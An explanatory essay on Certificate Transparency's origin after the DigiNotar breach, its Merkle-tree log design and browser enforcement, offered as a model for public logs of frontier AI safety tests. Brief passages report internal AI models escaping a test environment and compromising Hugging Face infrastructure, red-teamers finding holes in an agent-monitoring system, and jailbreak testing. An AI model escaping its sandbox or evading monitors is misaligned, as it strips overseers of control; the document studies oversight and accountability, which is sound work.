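# Certificate Transparency as a precedent for public append-only logs of AI safety records

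## Website certificates and AI safety records

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Engineers at Google designed it after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in 2011. Before CT, if an issuer made a certificate for a website without the owner's permission, by mistake or on purpose, the owner had no reliable way to find out. CT let owners search the logs for such certificates and gave browser makers evidence they could use to act against the issuer.

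Since 2020, researchers have proposed comparable logs for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but no such log exists yet. An AI safety log would be public and append-only, so a developer could add entries but could not change or remove them without detection. The log would record the safety tests the developer ran on a model, the decisions it made based on the results, and its approval of the release.

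### How a browser checks a site

A person who opens a bank's website sends data across networks that neither controls. Someone on the route can answer in the bank's place with a copy of its login page. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the browser could set up a private connection to the impostor. The browser also has to verify that the encryption key it is given belongs to the bank.

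A certificate is a signed statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website name. The organisation that issues it is called a certificate authority (CA). The Certificate Transparency project's website describes how a certificate is issued. The site's owner generates a public and a private key and sends the CA a request containing the public key. The CA checks that the applicant controls the name, for instance by asking them to put a random value in the domain's DNS record, the public directory entry that tells computers where to find the site. If the check succeeds, the CA puts the name and the public key into a certificate and signs it. This check usually confirms only that the applicant controls the name, so a swindler who registers a name of their own can get a valid certificate for it.

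When a browser later connects, the server sends this certificate together with those of its issuers. The browser checks each signature in the chain until it reaches a root certificate that came with the browser or the operating system. It also checks that the name on the site's certificate matches the address. The server has to prove that it holds the matching private key, because anyone can copy the public certificate. The two sides can then agree on a temporary key for the session. The user sees none of this unless a check fails.

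### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" with a capital letter into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and the function is designed so that finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A hash can therefore identify the contents of a file without revealing them.

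*A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*, a post on the internet security blog Educated Guesswork, gives the example of a streaming service that cuts a two-hour film into 1,440 five-second pieces and sends the hash of each over a secure connection, about 46 kilobytes in all. The service can then send the film over an insecure connection, because the viewer's software hashes each piece before playing it and detects any substitution. CT's logs extend this idea with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top hash commits to every entry beneath it.

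A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a private key. The arithmetic of RSA, a widely used method, works even with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of a document is 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the document's hash. If somebody alters the document so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails because it still gives 4. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

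A valid signature shows which key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the document is true. A certificate authority can sign a false certificate, and a developer could sign a false test result.

### Many issuers, any name

Each browser or operating-system maker runs a root program, its process for deciding which CAs its software trusts. In August 2020, Firefox trusted 147 root certificates from 52 organisations, and Microsoft Windows trusted 255 from 101. Nearly any CA can issue a certificate for any domain name, as Educated Guesswork points out, so each CA is a single point of failure for the whole system.

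A bank that buys its certificates from a careful CA can still be harmed by mistakes at any other CA. A browser can't distinguish a misissued certificate (one that breaks the issuing rules) from any other, because the CA's signature on it is genuine. Before CT, the bank knew which certificates it had requested but had no list of others issued in its name. Browser makers could stop trusting a CA but had little evidence for deciding when to do so. Users, who stood to lose money, could not tell when a certificate had been misissued.

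Certificate Transparency (CT) detects wrongly issued certificates rather than preventing them. Prevention would require an automatic way to establish who owns a domain name, but certificate authorities (CAs) need discretion because an owner who loses their keys must still be able to recover the name. CAs therefore still decide who gets a certificate, but they record the certificates they issue in public logs. Site owners, or monitors that read the logs for them, look for certificates that should not have been issued. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack evidence of logging, so a secret certificate is of little use to an attacker.

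After an honest mistake, the CA revokes the certificate and fixes the fault. After serious or repeated failures, a root program can distrust the CA, so that the program's software stops accepting that CA's certificates. Educated Guesswork attributes much of CT's value to the threat of distrust. It also acknowledges that while a large, well-run company may know every certificate it has requested, a bad certificate for a small site could easily go unnoticed.

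### What a frontier developer produces before a release

An AI developer's equivalent of issuing a certificate takes longer and starts with evaluation runs. Each run is one test of one version of the model under particular conditions, which can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. These tests were run without the extra safeguards of the public product. In one of them, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. A model that withstands a single attempt 99% of the time would withstand 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time, so a score on this test means little to a reader who does not know n.

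The developer then judges the results against its safety framework, a published set of rules for how it tests models and which safeguards it requires before use or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

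Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says this can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway.

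Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which reports test results, safeguards and remaining risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes some evaluations by outsiders, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's announcements date parts of this process for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent tests had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, it judged in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. It released the model and its system card on 3 September. By the end of the month, the card's change log listed six updates. One corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

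OpenAI was fairly open about this and disclosed the error itself. But a reader who kept no copy of the first version can rely only on the company's change log. Developers also change their safety rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August, between the two judgements on Astra, that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. To check whether a developer followed its rules, a reader has to know which version was in force at the time.

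### What outsiders can see

The public sees the framework, the system card and whatever else the developer chooses to release, but generally not the run-by-run record behind the card or the internal advice that the leadership acted on.

Outsiders also generally can't tell whether the published set of results is complete. Suppose a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities five times, with different tools and prompts, and publishes only the run with the lowest score. Every figure in the system card would be accurate, but readers would underestimate what the model can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Readers would be unable to check these things even if every developer were honest. Tools for comparing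 developers' reporting have the same limitation. The one in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) relies on the published record, so it can't account for unpublished runs.

Redaction is a milder problem than omission. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and commits to disclosing each redaction in it. The contents list of its first report under version 3 of its policy includes an appendix marked as redacted, so readers know that something is missing, though not what. If a developer leaves out an evaluation entirely, the report has no such mark. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development activities and to have AI search them for problems. It plans to publish noteworthy findings but does not promise to publish the logs.

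Some outside testers see more by arrangement with the developer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates each step of one such arrangement. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. An early variant with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published this account on 2 December, two weeks after the release.

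A survey of practice as of December 2025 by Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and that system cards sometimes did not name outside evaluators. Access has deepened a little since then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases in which evaluators worked inside a developer. In March 2026 one person from METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and compromised the production infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved. The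 chief executives of both developers have since promised to host more such assessments. These would help the evaluators directly, but the public would still depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### The four parts of the comparison

Certificate Transparency made the actions of certificate authorities visible and gave browser makers grounds to punish them. A similar log for AI developers can show that a developer recorded a result by a certain date and has not altered the record since, but it cannot by itself show that the developer recorded every result. Browsers address omission by rejecting unlogged certificates, which removes most of the reason to hide one. A hidden evaluation run, however, is still useful to the developer, who has learned the result.

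Four parts of the two systems need comparing:

- What is logged: CAs log certificates, which follow a common format and come in enormous numbers. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, was issuing more than three million a day when Educated Guesswork described it. An AI safety log would hold evaluation runs, judgements and approvals, which differ from one developer to the next and may contain secrets.
- Who reads it: A site owner knows which certificates it asked for and can recognise a false one. Nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable list of the evaluations that ought to be there, although employees and outside testers know part of it.
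- What counts as a breach: A certificate that the owner of the name never authorised is a plain case. Safety frameworks are much looser. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored those of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median was 18% and the best 34%, and wording such as "may consider" often made it difficult to determine whether a company had kept a commitment.
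- Who refuses or punishes: A browser maker can make a CA's certificates useless to most of the CA's customers. It is far less clear who could do that to an AI model. Regulators are one candidate, since laws in California and the European Union now attach duties to safety frameworks.

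## 2011 to 2013: the DigiNotar break-in and the design of the log

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. Browsers around the world accepted its website certificates, and the Dutch government relied on it for services such as vehicle registration. In July 2011 an intruder used its servers to make at least 531 false certificates. In August somebody used one to impersonate Google to users in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), from the Dutch security company Fox-IT, is the fullest account of the break-in and reconstructs it from disk copies of 265 computers.

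### A false certificate for Google

The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. The servers that issued certificates stood in a secured room, on a part of the network with no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by relaying connections through other machines in the company. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found that the web servers ran outdated software and that a single username and password opened all the certificate servers. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July.

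On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the company's office records, and it showed a mismatch. They revoked 128 certificates at once and another 204 over the next eight days, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the break-in. But they had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. Prins reported that its serial number was not in DigiNotar's records, so searching those records could not have found it.

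Large-scale use of this certificate began on 4 August. The attackers probably planted false entries in the directories that translate website names into network addresses, so that people looking for Google reached an impostor site. That site presented the false certificate, which carried a genuine DigiNotar signature. Many browsers also checked with DigiNotar's server whether the company had revoked the certificate. The server returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of, as was standard at the time. It returned that response 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses.

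About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came from proxies and similar relays. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of people, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent these requests. The attackers could probably read their victims' email and steal the cookies that kept them logged in. With access to a mailbox, they could also reset the victim's passwords on other services.

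On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that the Chrome browser had blocked the site with a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys it would accept for Google's sites, and the false certificate failed that extra check. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, 50 days after the intruder had made it.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then removed DigiNotar from its root program permanently. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. DigiNotar had known for six weeks about false certificates, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons site, and had not told Mozilla. Nobody could establish how many false certificates existed. People were already encountering them in use. Comodo, a much larger CA, had suffered a similar break-in that March but reported it immediately, and Mozilla had kept it in the program. The Dutch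 state took operational control of DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### No list to consult

In July, even Google had no public list where it could look up the false certificate. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, knew about the real certificates for google.com but did not know whether others existed, according to notes for a 2012 talk, *Certificate Transparency*.

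Researchers at several projects scanned the internet for certificates, including one run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mozilla used the foundation's data to help find DigiNotar's customers after the break-in. But a scanner collects only the certificates that servers present to it, so it can miss an impostor server that responds only to people on certain Iranian networks.

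DigiNotar's private records were unreliable because the intruder had full control of all eight certificate servers, which generally stored their own log files. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so they could not treat the absence of a suspicious entry as evidence that nothing had happened. Any AI developer's internal record of safety tests would have the same weakness if the people or programs under scrutiny could edit it.

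### Pinning and Convergence

The check that exposed the attack is called public key pinning. The browser holds a list of acceptable keys for a site and rejects any other key, even if a trusted CA has vouched for it. Google could easily do this for its own sites because it also made the browser. For other sites, somebody had to add each list to the browser's code and update it whenever the site changed its keys. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, replying to readers under the DigiNotar announcement, thought pinning might help in the short term but objected that hardcoding "doesn't scale".

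Some browsers later let sites set their own pins through a header, a line of instructions sent with a web page. This removed the bottleneck at the browser maker, but a site that lost its pinned key became unreachable for returning visitors until the pin expired. Short expiry times limited the damage but gave little protection. Netcraft's March 2016 survey, described in *secure websites shun http public key pinning*, found the header on fewer than 0.1% of certificates, and a third of the sites that used it had set it up wrongly.

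Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, announced a plan to remove the header from Chrome, and to remove the built-in pins once Chrome required Certificate Transparency for all publicly trusted certificates. Keeler (2019), in *intent to unship*, announced that Mozilla would remove the header from its browser.

In August 2011, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike presented Convergence, which built on Perspectives, a project that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had described in 2008 (Willis, *Convergence*, 2011). The browser checks whether several independent servers, called notaries, receive the same certificate for a site as the user does. Users choose which notaries to trust and can drop any that misbehave. A notary outside Iran would presumably have received Google's real certificate, which would not have matched the false one.

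Langley rejected Convergence for Chrome within days of the DigiNotar affair. *Why not Convergence?* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, argues that 99.99% of Chrome's users would never change the default notaries, so Google would have to run them itself to be sure that the browser kept working. Every user's browser would then report to Google which sites it was checking, and a fault at the notaries would stop people from browsing. Hotel and airport networks also often block all outside connections until the guest has logged in, so the browser couldn't reach a notary before then.

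Notaries could also raise false alarms. They cannot tell a site that has just renewed its certificate from a site under attack, and a large site may use several certificates at once. According to SecurityWeek, few organisations had a reason to pay for running notaries. Three years after the launch, *Forced Perspectives* (Bates, Pletcher and colleagues, 2014) still described adoption as slow.

### The plan for a public log

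Ben Laurie, also at Google, was working with Langley on an alternative. On 22 November 2011, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) set out their goal of making it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge.

The failures of the other remedies constrained the design. A browser could not stop to consult a third party before loading a page, so the website had to deliver any evidence that its certificate had been logged. The design had to work without replacing every web server overnight. It also could not leave users to decide whether to trust a certificate, because they do not understand certificate warnings.

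Lists published by the CAs themselves would meet these conditions but catch only honest mistakes, because a dishonest CA, or an intruder who controlled one, would leave the bad certificate off. Laurie and Langley therefore had independent log operators keep the list, and planned for browsers to refuse certificates that came without evidence of logging. They designed the log so that outsiders could check it and would not have to trust the operators.

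Laurie, Langley and their colleague Emilia Kasper published the full design in June 2013 as RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency*. RFCs are the Internet Engineering Task Force's numbered documents for technical standards and for experiments such as this one.

### From precertificate to signed promise

The easiest place to put evidence of logging is inside the certificate, because every web server already sends its certificate to the browser. But the log has to sign the certificate's contents, and a certificate can't include a signature over itself.

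The CA gets around this by first making a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marking that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs the precertificate and submits it to one or more logs. Under RFC 6962, this signature is a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so signing a false precertificate is as serious as issuing the false certificate.

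The CA also sends the chain of certificates that links the precertificate to a root on the log's list. The chain identifies the CA responsible, and requiring it stops people from flooding the log with certificates they made themselves. The log checks the signatures in the chain and stores all of it, but does not check whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate.

The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the time, the log's identity and a signature over the contents of the planned certificate. The CA removes the special marking, inserts the SCT, signs the result and gives the finished certificate to the site. A browser that receives the certificate can take out the SCT, reconstruct what the log signed, and check the signature with the log's public key, all without contacting the log. A server with suitable software can instead send SCTs separately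 during the connection.

An SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log, and does not prove that the log has done so. Laurie explained why in *Certificate Transparency*, an article in the magazine *acmqueue*. The designers had first wanted to put a full proof of inclusion in each certificate. But a log needs copies in several places to stay available during faults, and the copies have to agree on the order of the entries before the log can produce a proof. Reaching agreement could take hours or days after a network failure, and CAs refused to wait that long to issue a certificate. A log can sign a promise in under a millisecond once it has stored the certificate safely.

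Each log has a maximum merge delay, the longest it may take to keep this promise. Site owners want a short delay, because a false certificate can be in use for that long before it appears in public. Log operators want enough time to recover from software errors. When Laurie wrote the article, the designers had not settled on a figure but expected it to be between a few hours and a couple of days.

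### How the tree of hashes works

At regular intervals the log adds its new certificates to the Merkle tree. RFC 6962 builds the tree from two formulas. For a single entry d, the leaf hash is

SHA-256(0x00 || d)

and for two neighbouring hashes, left and right, the hash of the node above them is

SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

The sign || means joining two strings end to end. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The log hashes each entry to make a leaf, then combines the hashes in pairs, level by level, until one remains. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the same rule applies inside the right branch, so the same list always produces the same tree. For example, seven entries split into four and three, and the three into two and one.

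The prefixes differ so that nobody can pass off a node as an entry. Without them, the top hash of a log with two entries would be the hash of their two leaf hashes joined together. A log whose only entry consisted of those joined hashes would have the same top hash. With the prefixes, the input for an entry always starts with zero and the input for a node with one, so the two inputs can never be the same.

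### An example with eight entries

A toy hash with two digits shows the procedure. To hash an entry, multiply it by 7 and keep the last two digits. To combine two hashes, add 3 times the left one, 7 times the right one and 1, and again keep the last two digits. The two rules take the place of the two prefixes. Eight numbers stand for the eight certificates:

```
top hash                           19
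                             /            \
                       20                      94
                    /      \                /      \
                 78          55          46          65
                /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
leaf hashes   84    75    17    29    71    76    18    30
entries       12    25    31    47    53    68    74    90
```

The first entry is 12, and 7 × 12 is 84. The second is 25, and 7 × 25 is 175, which leaves 75 as the last two digits. Combining them gives 3 × 84 + 7 × 75 + 1 = 778, so the node above them is 78. The other nodes follow the same way, up to the top hash, which is 19.

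Suppose a reader has a copy of the top hash and wants to know whether 68, the sixth entry, is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof made up of the hashes 71, 65 and 20, which are the neighbours the reader needs to compute the top hash from 68.

1. The reader hashes the entry: 7 × 68 = 476, which leaves 76.
2. The neighbour 71 is on the left: 3 × 71 + 7 × 76 + 1 = 746, which leaves 46.
3. The neighbour 65 is on the right: 3 × 46 + 7 × 65 + 1 = 594, which leaves 94.
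4. The neighbour 20 is on the left: 3 × 20 + 7 × 94 + 1 = 719, which leaves 19.

The result matches the top hash, so the entry is in the log. The reader did not need to see any of the other seven entries.

Now suppose the log operator changes 68 to 86. The leaf hash changes from 76 to 02, the node above it from 46 to 28, the next one from 94 to 40, and the top hash from 19 to 41. Anyone who kept the old top hash can see that the log has changed.

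The top hash changes both when somebody tampers with the log and when an honest entry is added, so readers use a consistency proof to tell the two apart. When the log had only six entries, its top hash combined 20, which covers the first four, with 46, which covers the fifth and sixth. The calculation was 3 × 20 + 7 × 46 + 1 = 383, and keeping the last two digits gives 83. A reader who saved 83 and now sees 19 requests proof that the log has only added entries since then. The proof consists of the hashes 46, 65 and 20.

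The reader first combines 20 and 46 and gets 83, the old top hash. Next, the reader combines 46 with 65, the hash of the two new entries, and gets 94. Finally, the reader combines 20 and 94 and gets 19, the new top hash. Both calculations use the hashes 20 and 46, so the first six entries are the same in both versions.

If the operator had changed 68 to 86 between the two versions, the new top hash would be 41. A proof using the old value, 46, would give 19 for the new tree instead of 41, and a proof using the altered value, 28, would give 57 for the old tree instead of 83. The toy hash has only a hundred possible values, so a cheat could soon find numbers that happened to fit, but this is infeasible with SHA-256.

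### Short proofs for long logs

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level between the entry and the top of the tree. Each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof in a full tree with n entries needs log₂ n hashes. A proof needs ten hashes for 1,024 entries, 20 for about a million and about 30 for a log with a billion certificates. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one.

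Because the proofs are so short, an ordinary computer can check a huge log without downloading it. But whoever runs the check needs a top hash that the log's operator can't later deny publishing. Each time the log adds entries, it therefore publishes a signed tree head, which contains the top hash, the number of entries and the time, with a signature covering all three. The log must always be able to supply a signed tree head no older than the maximum merge delay. If no new certificates have arrived, it signs the same top hash again with a new time.

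A browser that has accepted an SCT can later ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the merge delay has passed and the log can't provide one, the SCT is signed evidence that the log's operator broke its promise to add the certificate. Asking about a single certificate would reveal to the operator which site the user had visited, so RFC 6962 suggests asking for a batch of proofs or going through a trusted auditor.

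Monitors have more work to do, because they have to read every new entry to look for false certificates. They download the entries, rebuild the tree and compare the result with the signed tree head. They repeat this when the next signed tree head appears.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revised the design in December 2021. The tree and both formulas stayed the same, but logs could now use hash functions other than SHA-256, and servers could send inclusion proofs along with SCTs. The precertificate also got its own format. In the first version it was technically a certificate with the same serial number as the finished one, although certificate rules require unique serial numbers.

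The two documents also differ on how far to trust a log. The 2013 text presents the tree as a way to avoid blind trust, because readers can compare the tree heads they received. The 2021 text warns that a log can show different contents to different readers (a split view). It says clients must treat each log as a trusted third party until a remedy is available.

### Detection without prevention

If browsers had required SCTs in July 2011, they would have refused the false Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had submitted it to the logs, where it would have become public within the merge delay. With a delay of one day, Google could have found it by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass attack began. In Langley's analysis, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to compromise a CA and enough logs to supply the required SCTs. The attacker would also have to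 either cut the victim's browser off permanently from anyone who could compare tree heads with it or compromise the auditor the browser relied on.

The design detects false certificates but does not prevent them. A browser accepts a false certificate as soon as the certificate has its signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), possibly before the log entry is public. The certificate may keep working until the domain owner notices the entry and the CA or browser maker acts.

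An inclusion proof does not show that an entry is true, either. In the example, the calculation for 68 leads to 19 whether 68 stands for a certificate the owner requested or one an intruder made.

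## 2013 to 2025: how browsers made unlogged certificates useless

When RFC 6962 came out in June 2013, no CA had to use it. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) reports that the logs at first held mainly certificates from Google and GoDaddy, a large CA. It lists privacy, the protection of business information and security among the reasons not to log. A CA that logged had to change its issuing software, reveal its customers to rivals and make its mistakes public. Customers had little reason to ask for logging, because a certificate worked just as well without it.

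A log that is missing many certificates is not much use, because a domain owner who finds nothing suspicious in it cannot conclude that no false certificate exists. But a browser that required logging from the start would have blocked most of the encrypted web. Google therefore first required logging for only a small group of certificates, with a mild penalty for those left unlogged.

### The green bar, 2015

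An extended-validation (EV) certificate costs more than an ordinary one because the CA also verifies which organisation is behind the site. Browsers used to show the organisation's name in green beside the address. In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would stop showing the name for EV certificates without evidence of logging. The rule covered certificates issued from 1 January 2015, and Google exempted older ones already in the logs. A site whose certificate broke the rule still opened without a warning.

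*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) found from the logs that most CAs did not start putting SCTs into their EV certificates until the month before the deadline, despite more than a year's notice. There were also too few logs, because Google wanted SCTs from independent operators and in November 2014 most CAs could use only one log outside Google, called Alpha. That December, *An update on Certificate Transparency and EV within Chrome* (Sleevi, 2014) announced that Chrome would temporarily relax the independence rule and would reject Alpha because of operational failures.

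By August 2015, Chrome was not showing the green bar for more than 10,000 EV certificates, 5% of the total, according to Netcraft's *Thousands short-changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome*. One was on the login page of Lloyds Bank. It was issued by Symantec, which charged $995 a year for an EV certificate, while one of its other brands sold ordinary certificates for $10.95. A Google bug caused some of the failures by leaving certificates off its list of exemptions. But 42% of the affected certificates were issued after the rule began, so CAs were still selling EV certificates that did not get the green bar in Chrome.

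### All new certificates, 2018

From June 2016, Chrome rejected new unlogged certificates from Symantec, which had misissued certificates. That October, Sleevi (2016) said in *Announcement* that Chrome would treat every publicly trusted CA the same way from October 2017. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, a CA, replied that some customers could live without the green bar, but that an untrusted certificate was a much more severe penalty. Bruce Morton of Entrust, another CA, asked whether Google would forbid unlogged certificates. Sleevi answered that CAs could still issue them, but Chrome would not trust them by default. Under Google's policy, issuing an unlogged certificate still does not count as misissuance or break the rules of Chrome's root program, but the certificate does not work in Chrome.

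*Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) postponed the rule to April 2018 to give other browser makers, log operators, server developers and large companies more time. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018) gave CAs final notice. If a CA issued a certificate after 30 April 2018 without logging it, visitors would see a full-page warning instead of the site. Chrome would also block images and scripts from servers using such certificates. DigiCert, a large CA, had already begun logging all its new public certificates by default on 1 February. Chrome began enforcing the rule in late July.

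The cut-off date let sites keep their old certificates until they expired. It also let a CA avoid logging a certificate by backdating it. Certificates from a company's own private CA were exempt, and companies could switch off the check on devices they managed.

### Apple, Firefox and Android

Apple followed within months. Spann and Basile told CAs in *Apple Program Updates* (2018) that Apple would require at least two SCTs for certificates issued after 15 October 2018 and would start enforcing this late that year. DigiCert (2018) reported that Apple took its first list of accepted logs from Chrome's.

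Firefox began requiring Certificate Transparency more than six years after Chrome. Mozilla had an experimental version of the check by 2018 but left it switched off because of an unsolved performance problem, and Stark and colleagues report that some Firefox developers doubted whether the security benefit justified the work. According to Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency*, enforcement began in test versions with version 133. In February 2025, Keeler's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* announced it for all desktop users of version 135. Firefox for Android followed with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

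Phone apps other than browsers, such as banking apps, also make encrypted connections. On Android 16 a developer can turn on the operating system's CT check for an app, and on Android 17 it is on by default, according to *Network security precautions in Android* (2026). Android 15 and earlier do not support it.

### What the browser checks

Chrome keeps a list of the logs it accepts, with each log's public key, operator and current state. When a site presents its certificate, Chrome uses these keys to check the signatures on the SCTs. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs SCTs from two different logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome must still accept at least one of the logs when it checks the certificate. The others may have retired, provided they signed before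 retirement.

Suppose a 90-day certificate has SCTs from logs A and B. It passes if Google runs A and Cloudflare runs B, but fails if Google runs both. If A is retired, the certificate still passes as long as B remains in service. If both are retired, the site needs a new certificate. These rules apply to SCTs embedded in a certificate. A server that sends SCTs separately can replace them at any time, and Chrome requires at least two of them to come from logs still in service.

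Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found that Firefox and Safari require the same numbers of SCTs. Chrome and Firefox each trusted seven log operators, and Safari trusted eight.

Google publishes a new list of logs every day. A copy of Chrome that hasn't received a new list for 70 days stops requiring SCTs, because it would otherwise reject valid certificates recorded in logs that had opened since its last update. The drawback is that it then accepts unlogged certificates too.

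### Why a promise is enough for the browser

Treitz and Künnemann found no browser that checks inclusion proofs itself. Asking the log for one would delay the page and reveal which site the user was visiting, and a new certificate might not be in the log yet. Checking an SCT is much quicker. In September 2018 it took Chrome a median of 1.1 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took less than 13.3 milliseconds.

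If browsers rely on a log's promise to include a certificate, a CA and a dishonest log can work together to hide a false one. Laurie (2014), in *Proposed changes to EV/CT Plan*, conceded that they could hide it for at least the merge delay. The original plan for inclusion proofs would have prevented this. Beattie thought requiring independent logs was excessive when only the green bar was at stake. Laurie had held a similar view, but others argued that two independent logs would make collusion harder.

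Under the current rule, an attacker generally needs the help of a CA and two log operators. Hardenize, which tests website security, points out that the attacker needs fewer parties if the CA runs one of the logs. Most logs also use the same software, so a single flaw could expose several of them. For users who opt in, Chrome has some SCTs checked against the logs afterwards.

### How the change affected users

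Most of the researchers who made the 2019 measurements worked at Google and one worked at Cloudflare, so they were assessing a project their employers had invested in. But they had data that outsiders lacked. They took the share of traffic that complied from Chrome's usage statistics, which users can opt out of, and details of failures from error reports that people had agreed to send. They also tested three lists of websites using records from Google's web crawler, and read 75 threads in Chrome's help forum.

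In the week ending 1 February 2018, three months before the cut-off date, 63.2% of encrypted connections already met Chrome's policy, as did 71.1% of requests (one connection can carry several). The share of sites was lower, at 54.0% of the encrypted sites among the 10,000 most popular and 36.0% and 43.2% in two broader lists. Much of this compliance came from a few companies. Among the compliant sites in the top 10,000, 42.4% used certificates obtained by Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites and logged voluntarily. Another 26.8% used certificates from Symantec, which was already under Chrome's special rule.

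By the week ending 2 September, a few weeks after general enforcement began, Chrome required SCTs on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. This meant Chrome blocked about two in every thousand of all the connections it checked. Users would have noticed fewer failures, because some blocked connections carry only an image or a tracking script. CT failures made up 3.4% of full-page certificate errors that week, up from 0.02% in February. The ten sites that caused the most CT errors had no SCTs, and eight were government sites. Chromium's Certificate Transparency documentation had warned that government-run CAs were the most likely to be unprepared.

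The warnings worked less well. Users clicked through 49.0% of them, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. In 19% of the forum threads, people said that the site worked in another browser or that they would use one. Many of the threads dated from a 2016 bug that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged certificates, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, they show that a browser maker can lose users by enforcing a rule before its competitors do, and that users who switch lose the protection.

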